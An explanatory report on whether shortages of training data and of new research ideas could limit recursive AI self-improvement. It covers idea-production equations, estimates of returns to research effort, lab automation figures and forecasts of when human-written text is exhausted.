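# Data scarcity and the need for new ideas as limits on recursive AI self-improvement

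## What recursive self-improvement is and where data and ideas enter it

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute to the next round. Many researchers expect the process to speed up as people hand over more of the work, and some expect an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months. Others doubt it, partly because AI systems learn from data, and good data may run short. Another reason for doubt is that AI research needs new ideas, and nobody yet knows how far AI systems can supply them.

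People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it in the 2000s, and note that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly every technology. At the other extreme, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Most research falls well short of that. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests, while a person audits the results. A broad sense is more useful for questions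 about limits, because a shortage of data or ideas can slow the process long before it can run without people.

### Once round the loop

Companies such as Anthropic build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to predict each word from the words before it. This gives it broad knowledge but little ability to carry out instructions, which it gains in post-training. Human experts write demonstrations for the model to imitate, and engineers put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best where a machine can check the answer, such as by running tests on a piece of code. Engineers call a simulated task with its scoring program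 an environment. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, likens these environments to video games and gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours of training.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used in training a model. Researchers spend much of their effort getting more out of each operation, with cleaner text, a better network design or a scoring program that is harder to cheat. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better data or better algorithms. As one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of roughly two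 and a half a year, though predicting text is only part of what people now want from a model.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns little from web pages that repeat one another. She asks the current model to write a program that removes near-duplicates. The model writes it, trains a dozen small test models, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text, and has results by morning. The filter helps, so the company uses it in the next large training run, and the new model is more capable for the same compute. The new model is also better at writing code, so the researcher can test her next idea in less time.

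Other technologies have similar loops. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips run better tools for designing chips. They think AI may differ in how much of its developers' work it can take over. The loop can also be fast in software, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once models do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. These differences have drawn attention to a software intelligence explosion, a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration that comes from better algorithms and data alone while the stock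 of hardware stays roughly fixed.

### Where data and ideas come in

Data, such as the web pages in the example, is an input to training, and ideas, such as the researcher's suspicion, are an input to research. Cunningham and colleagues diagram the loop with a separate production process for research and for training. In the first, human and artificial research labour produces more efficient algorithms. In the second, those algorithms combine with training compute and data to produce capabilities. Weakness in either process weakens the whole loop. A company gains little from excellent algorithms if it has no suitable data to train on, and one with plenty of data but no new ideas keeps building much the same model.

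An idea can be large or small. The Transformer architecture, the network design behind today's language models, was a large one. Mixture of experts, a later refinement that switches on only part of the network for each word, was smaller, and the duplicate filter above is smaller still. Researchers also need to choose among ideas, since every experiment uses compute and a laboratory can think of far more experiments than it can run. Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which problems, ideas and experiments will prove worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues give AI systems' lack of taste as one reason why human labour might continue to limit the pace. Chen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a line of research has succeeded and deciding what is worth checking. Better automatic checks would help only with the first.

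Data and ideas affect each other. The researcher Tom Davidson observes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that there is abundant data on how to write code but much less that demonstrates good research taste. A shortage of ideas may therefore partly result from a shortage of data. A new idea about how models learn could in turn improve their sample efficiency, so that they need less data to acquire a skill. According to Transformer, a teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice to drive a car, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed for its vehicles. If AI systems could find a learning method that efficient, most worries about the supply of data would shrink. Much of the disagreement about data is therefore about how soon such an idea could come, and from whom.

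According to Chan and colleagues, the computing power that experiments need might also hold the loop back, as might the time some of the work takes. Training runs, for example, can take three months or more.

### From automation to explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote Good but disagree with him, and their definitions separate things that he treated as one.

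AI research is automatable, in their sense, when AI systems can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Research can be automatable without being automated, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. These economists use "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it more loosely, for any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition is more practical because physical quantities don't go to infinity.

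A hypothetical calculation shows why full automation does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose AI systems do all the research, each new generation doubles the laboratory's research output, and the first generation takes a year. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each generation requires more work than the one before. If it requires three times as much, the second generation takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though machines do all the research. If each generation requires only one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many generations would fit into four years, which is an explosion in the strict sense. Good's premise is true in both cases, but his inference leaves out how fast discoveries become harder to make, and that rate has to be measured.

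Cunningham and colleagues stress that the strength of the loop can change as it runs, so progress might accelerate for several generations and then stop accelerating. Scarce data or ideas could cause this by increasing the work each generation requires, or by leaving a necessary part of that work that AI systems cannot do. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, meaning skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, meaning skill at economically useful work in general. Narrow capabilities could improve much faster than broad ones, in which case the acceleration would stay mostly inside the laboratory.

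### Kinds of data shortage, and when they matter

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson divides "running out of data" into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, and he thanks Herbie Bradley for this scheme.

Quantity means having more of a kind of data the company already holds, such as more articles in the style of Wikipedia. Quality means having better demonstrations of the same skills. A company with millions of pages of mathematics, many of them muddled, might want an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard problems. It can also raise the average quality by filtering out the worst pages. Coverage means having demonstrations of skills that are missing from the existing dataset. Davidson's example is building a financial model in Excel. The training data may include many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one. Filtering cannot produce that record, so someone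 has to create it.

The effect of a shortage depends as much on when it occurs as on what is short. Davidson divides the future roughly into three periods. During the first, scaling, companies continue as they have until AI matches human researchers, meaning that a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human staff. The software intelligence explosion follows, inside a data centre, and then broad deployment, when AI learns thousands of particular jobs across the economy. A shortage during scaling postpones the explosion, while one during the explosion slows or ends it. If data runs short only at deployment, AI will be very good at AI research but slow to become useful in a factory or a law office.

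Davidson thinks that limited data quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that poor coverage could significantly delay the automation of AI research. He is much less worried about data slowing the intelligence explosion itself, and would be surprised if data problems made it take more than twice as long. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told the publication Transformer that he expects a longer delay, because AI research requires many skills, each learned through real-world experience that no dataset contains. Both expect data to slow progress at the start, but they disagree about whether the delay will be months or years.

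### How far the automation has gone

AI does not yet match human researchers, but the companies' figures for 2026 show its share of their work rising quickly. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, cite Anthropic's statement that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". All of these claims come from the companies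 themselves, which have products to sell. The code figure is also weak evidence about who supplies the ideas, since a person may have decided what every line was for.

The closest thing to an outside check came in November 2026 from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as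 productive, which is hard to reconcile with models improving only about twice as fast. Either they overrate the tool, or something other than their own output determines how fast the models improve.

The findings differ for data and ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant limits from data, compute or algorithmic progress over the next 12 months, though METR says it is not confident in this judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises another conclusion, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot verify either finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)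 discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of speed-up. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said it based the decision on the overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet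 the threshold.

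## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it dies out

AI research can speed up on its own only if AI adds to the research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Economists compare the two rates with an equation based on one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both apply versions of it to AI:

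dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute. E is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up the work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. A value below 1 is more realistic, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed by about 52%.

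The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement is once researchers have made the easy ones. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, E^λ ÷ A^β. If β were zero, a fixed staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that staff can achieve falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

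A company that wants steady growth therefore has to keep adding researchers. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, it needs about 78% more effort for each doubling of efficiency, so one doubling of effort supports 1.2 doublings of efficiency. That number is r, the returns to research effort, and it equals λ ÷ β. If effort doubles once while efficiency doubles r times, the top of the fraction grows by a factor of 2^λ and the bottom by 2^(rβ), so the growth rate stays the same only if λ = rβ. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows in proportion to it, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

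### Ideas get harder to find

The evidence that β is positive comes from many industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) compares research effort with the pace of progress. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

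The same figures imply a high r, even though they look like bad news for any feedback loop. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort supported nearly five doublings of the transistor count. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite similar numbers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though he and Eth think these estimates may be somewhat high.

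So ideas can become much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Chips do not do research, so Moore's law did not turn into an explosion. The extra engineers had to come from universities and other industries, and their number grew by only about 7% a year. AI software, by contrast, might supply its own researchers.

### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI systems take over all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. If they find a way to run the same model on half the compute, the company can run twice as many copies. Effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so E in the equation is a constant times A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ − β). It rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

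With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 and the third 5.2. The doubling times form a geometric series that sums to the first term divided by 1 − 0.933, or about 15 times the first doubling, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years.

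If β rises to 0.75, r falls to 0.8. Each doubling then takes 1.11 times as long as the one before, so the doubling times have no finite sum. Progress never stops, but the wait for the next doubling grows without limit. The table compares the two cases with the borderline one, assuming the first doubling takes six months in all three. Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold.

| λ | β | r | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
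|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 8.3 years |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal in the long run but fairly little in the first year or two, because a loop that is dying out can still be fast if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson imagine that a huge AI workforce has already cut the time for the first doubling of efficiency to a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. They guess that the capacity of the best AI systems currently grows by a similar amount each year, counting better chips and higher spending. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

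Even an explosive loop must eventually slow down. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, but they see no good reason to think that limit is only slightly above the level of human researchers.

The loop could also stall well below any physical limit if AI can improve only some parts of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. Suppose each uses half the compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that half to nothing, total compute use only halves, so overall efficiency can at most double. The result is a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends once the process AI can't improve uses most of the compute. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and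 less with designing new architectures. If so, a shortage of larger ideas might not become apparent until the spurt is over.

### Estimates of r for AI research

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reviewed ways of estimating such equations in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Ho and Whitfill applied one of these methods to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured effort by counting the papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and measured results with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown.

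The central estimates of r for the three subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which the loop dies out.

Chan and colleagues worked out what would happen if the central estimates held after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 in earlier work unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. A reliable ratio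 would help predict whether progress accelerates, but would help much less in predicting how quickly, because the doubling times depend on the difference between λ and β. If the ratio stays the same but λ is 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

Eth and Davidson had reached a wider range a few months earlier. They started from estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which put r at 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software varied from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought r might be up to twice as high once they counted gains made after pretraining, and perhaps twice as high again for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was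 growing quickly during past software progress, which might have been slower without that growth. Each of these adjustments is a judgement large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

The data behind all these estimates are poor. A count of language-model papers leaves out work the field borrowed from elsewhere, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research. To measure results, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each subfield, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

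Another estimate uses data from OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a third each year. Compute made up about two thirds of the research budget. Weighting the inputs accordingly gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

Automation would multiply a company's researchers but not the chips they run experiments on. If labour contributes only a third of research effort, only a third of r counts towards the loop, so even an r of 1.9 shrinks to about 0.6. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the supply of chips would determine the pace, and no value of r would produce an explosion.

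Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the result depended on the assumed size of experiments. Labour could substitute for compute unless research needed very large experiments, in which case each was of little use without the other. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute every experiment needs, and that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson's reply is reasonable for properties that change smoothly with model size, but some innovations look good in small models and fail in large ones.

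Even the speed of past software progress is uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho, who works at Epoch AI, argues that earlier estimates of r were wrong to assume that efficiency grew only threefold each year. His best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% credible interval of twofold to fiftyfold. If growth was steady and research effort grew no faster than previously thought, replacing threefold with tenfold roughly doubles r.

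But Ho also thinks that much of the measured gain came from scale-dependent innovations, which are algorithmic changes whose benefit grows with training compute. Companies obtained part of that gain by buying more chips, so crediting it all to research effort makes r look too high. Better data also accounts for part of the gain, though how much is uncertain. On balance, Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but he does not rule it out.

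The assumption that effort rises in proportion to efficiency also holds exactly for savings in running a model, but these studies use savings in training one. A company can use training savings to build a more capable model, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a genius, in which case r understates the strength of the loop.

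### The condition before full automation

AI so far does only part of the research, so whether progress already sustains its own acceleration depends on more than r. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. Under full automation, with effort rising in proportion to efficiency, the two added quantities multiply to 1, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

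To put numbers on this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests of AI systems into a single score. Their calibration has three steps:

- They set r at 1. A 2024 study estimated that software efficiency tripled each year, and they take research effort to have tripled as well, because staff numbers and computing power each grew about that fast.
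- They estimate from past models that a doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, and assume that a doubling of software efficiency does the same. In natural logarithms, which the formula uses, the slope is 6.5.
- They solve for the missing quantity. Research effort has to rise by at least 1 ÷ 6.5 for each additional point, which they give as 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

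The estimate of the actual figure is rougher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down, so the calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

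Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey, reported in the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, of how much engineers think they gain on their own tasks. Research also depends on compute for experiments, so total research effort would rise by less. So 9% is better read as a generous average for the period than as a central estimate.

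The threshold is no more certain, because it assumes that r is 1. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and a return of 9% would be enough. If r were 0.5, it would rise to about 31%. The calibration also treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, which is questionable because the benefits of some innovations depend on scale. Unlike some other models, it has no separate term for data.

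An average may also not show a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the return to each point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported to METR would just reach the 15% threshold if spread over 16 points. But the model they used is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their estimate may be too high.

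Research spending provides a check that doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much those AIs contribute. Cunningham and colleagues combine that share with an older estimate, based on different tasks and models, that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. At the top of that range, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at the bottom even the whole budget would not be enough.

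No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to running AI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on this is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

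## How much human-written text is left

AI companies have pretrained each generation of language models on far more human-written text than the last, while the public web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually use all the text worth using.

### Counting the stock

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of when AI developers will use up human-written text. They first predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues published a revision with a much larger estimate of the stock and a later date. They count text in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes, each worth about 0.8 of an English word.

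The revised calculation uses Google's search index as a proxy for the public web. The index holds roughly 250 billion pages (95% confidence interval 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each input, Villalobos and colleagues estimate 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

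They then assume that developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text, because much of it is too poor to be useful. They also assume that training on the same text more than once can be equivalent to having up to five times as much. These adjustments give an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The amount of distinct usable text is smaller, around 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens if the central estimate for the web is right. The estimate excludes private messages, images, video and anything written by AI.

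The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, because it assumed that roughly half of a good dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later research found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those collections, and that repetition did little harm. These findings made the estimated stock about 30 times larger, but moved the predicted date of running out by only four years, from 2024 to 2028, because demand was growing so fast.

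### The Chinchilla rule

The forecast of demand relies on a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 300 billion tokens. They then used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better than Gopher. They concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

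Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. If C is training compute and D is the number of tokens, the rule gives:

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

So a company with four times the compute should use twice the text. In Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used for leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, the best dataset size grows by a factor of 2 to 2.2 a year.

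Villalobos and colleagues averaged a forecast based on this rule with one that extrapolated the past growth of datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. They projected that a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028 (median), with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly a thousand times Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models when the forecast appeared.

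Journalists presented the forecast as a looming crisis. *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'* (O'Brien, 2024) quoted Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, comparing the use of text to a "literal gold rush". It also quoted a sceptic, the Toronto computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, who pointed out that developers could build models for particular tasks instead of ever larger general ones.

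### Where the forecast stands

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues warned that after 2028 the internet will not provide new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. They relied on the 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues rather than a new measurement, and their claim is stronger than the original. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2028 as the middle of a wide range of dates by which developers would use up the stock of human-written text, which need not be when progress slows. They thought developers would probably find ways around the shortage.

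Epoch AI's website still gave the 2024 figures in May 2026, but the inputs have changed since 2024. Epoch's table of training sets shows them growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold in the forecast. The table lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. It also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. This difference is unexplained, so Qwen3 is a safer starting point. Leading companies now publish very little about their training data, and some may already use more than 36 trillion tokens.

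The table shows when the largest training set would reach the low, central and high estimates of the effective stock, assuming the set contained 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and has grown since then in proportion to the square root of compute.

| Effective stock | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | October 2026 | August 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | May 2028 | December 2027 |
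| 1,000 trillion tokens | February 2030 | June 2029 |

The central dates are close to the original forecast. If datasets instead kept growing 3.7-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. Even a stock ten times as large would last only 3.3 years longer if demand doubled every year.

These dates would be later if companies followed the Chinchilla rule, which minimises only the cost of training. A company with many users also has to pay to run the model, so it often trains a smaller one on extra text, a practice known as overtraining. The largest Qwen3 model took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For that much compute, the rule gives 4 trillion tokens, a ninth of what Alibaba used. If datasets started at that size and compute grew fourfold a year, the stock would last until mid-2031. The comparison is rough because the rule comes from models that use their whole network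 for every token, while this Qwen3 model uses only part of its network.

A company that uses 5 times as many tokens per parameter on the same compute budget needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which brings the date forward by a little over a year. Using 100 times as many tokens per parameter takes 10 times as much text and brings the date forward by more than three years. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2027 and 2025 as the dates for these two cases.

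### Making the same text go further

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed stock of text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their result as showing that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, and that the benefit fell quickly after that. The 2024 forecast's adjustment for repetition also comes from their 2023 study.

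More recent experiments have looked at what a developer could do with limited text but plenty of compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

They began with the usual approach of making more passes over the data and using larger models. This helped until the models began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not help with new text. The best loss was 3.75. Muennighoff and colleagues had excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting their formula, in which extra passes could become useless but never harmful.

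Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages overfitting. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual strength. With this change, larger models kept improving, and the loss followed a simple formula, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, so the lowest possible loss is 3.43. The usual approach would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that loss.

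Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. The models in such an ensemble start from different random parameters and see the same text in different random orders, so they probably learn somewhat different things from it. Ensembles of larger models gave an estimated limit of 3.17, extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that limit. An actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times as much text.

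Running a whole ensemble for every user would take a lot of compute, but the researchers found that a single model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, kept 83% of the improvement. They trained it on a mixture of the original text and text that an ensemble of eight models had generated.

They also tried these methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, using 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. Eight copies, each trained on repeated passes over those tokens and then combined, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained conventionally on the full collection. A single copy trained on repeated passes scored only 35.8%, so much of the gain came from combining models.

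If the fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would delay exhaustion by more than two years. This delay would add to the gain from repeating data in the 2024 forecast, because the saving is measured against an approach that already repeats data. But the largest dataset in the pretraining experiments had only 1.6 billion tokens, and Qwen3's was more than 20,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with more data, though they acknowledge their fitted curves are noisy.

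The methods also use an enormous amount of compute. Each of the five models in the ensemble was 140 times as large as the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens, and was trained on the text about 16 times. Together they used roughly 11,000 times as much compute as training one model of the recommended size on the text once. The approach they were compared with also used far more compute than the rule recommends, so the increase over that approach was smaller.

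Time could also be a limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) obtained further gains by changing the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters, and by repacking the text into new sequences on each pass. However, the best results could require an impractical number of updates, and more chips don't remove the wait because each update depends on the one before. The experiments covered only dense models, which use the whole network for every token. According to the paper, mixture-of-experts models are especially likely to give different results, so changing the architecture could make repetition more or less useful.

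A developer can also keep the dataset fixed and put all additional compute into a larger model. A model makes prediction errors partly because it is too small and partly because it has seen too little text, and enlarging it can reduce only the first part. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this strategy can deliver the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a little over three years of progress. This gain overlaps with the savings Kim and colleagues found, which also rely on oversized models.

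### Other sources of human data

Images and video add little data relative to their file sizes. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, which makes the web's images equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of web text roughly quadruples the raw stock. With demand doubling every year, the larger stock would last only about two years longer, even if a language model learned as much from a token of video as from a token of text. Scientific and financial databases are much larger, but it is unclear how much a language model could learn from most of them.

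Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of private text, and using it would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that companies will use much of it, because doing so would seriously violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts also tend to be lower quality than web pages, and rival companies control different parts of the supply.

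Paying people to write more would be far too expensive at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, or roughly 90 trillion tokens, which is less than a third of the effective stock. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Text and other data from AI systems could be a much larger source. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may get past a data shortage relatively smoothly by training models on the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world.

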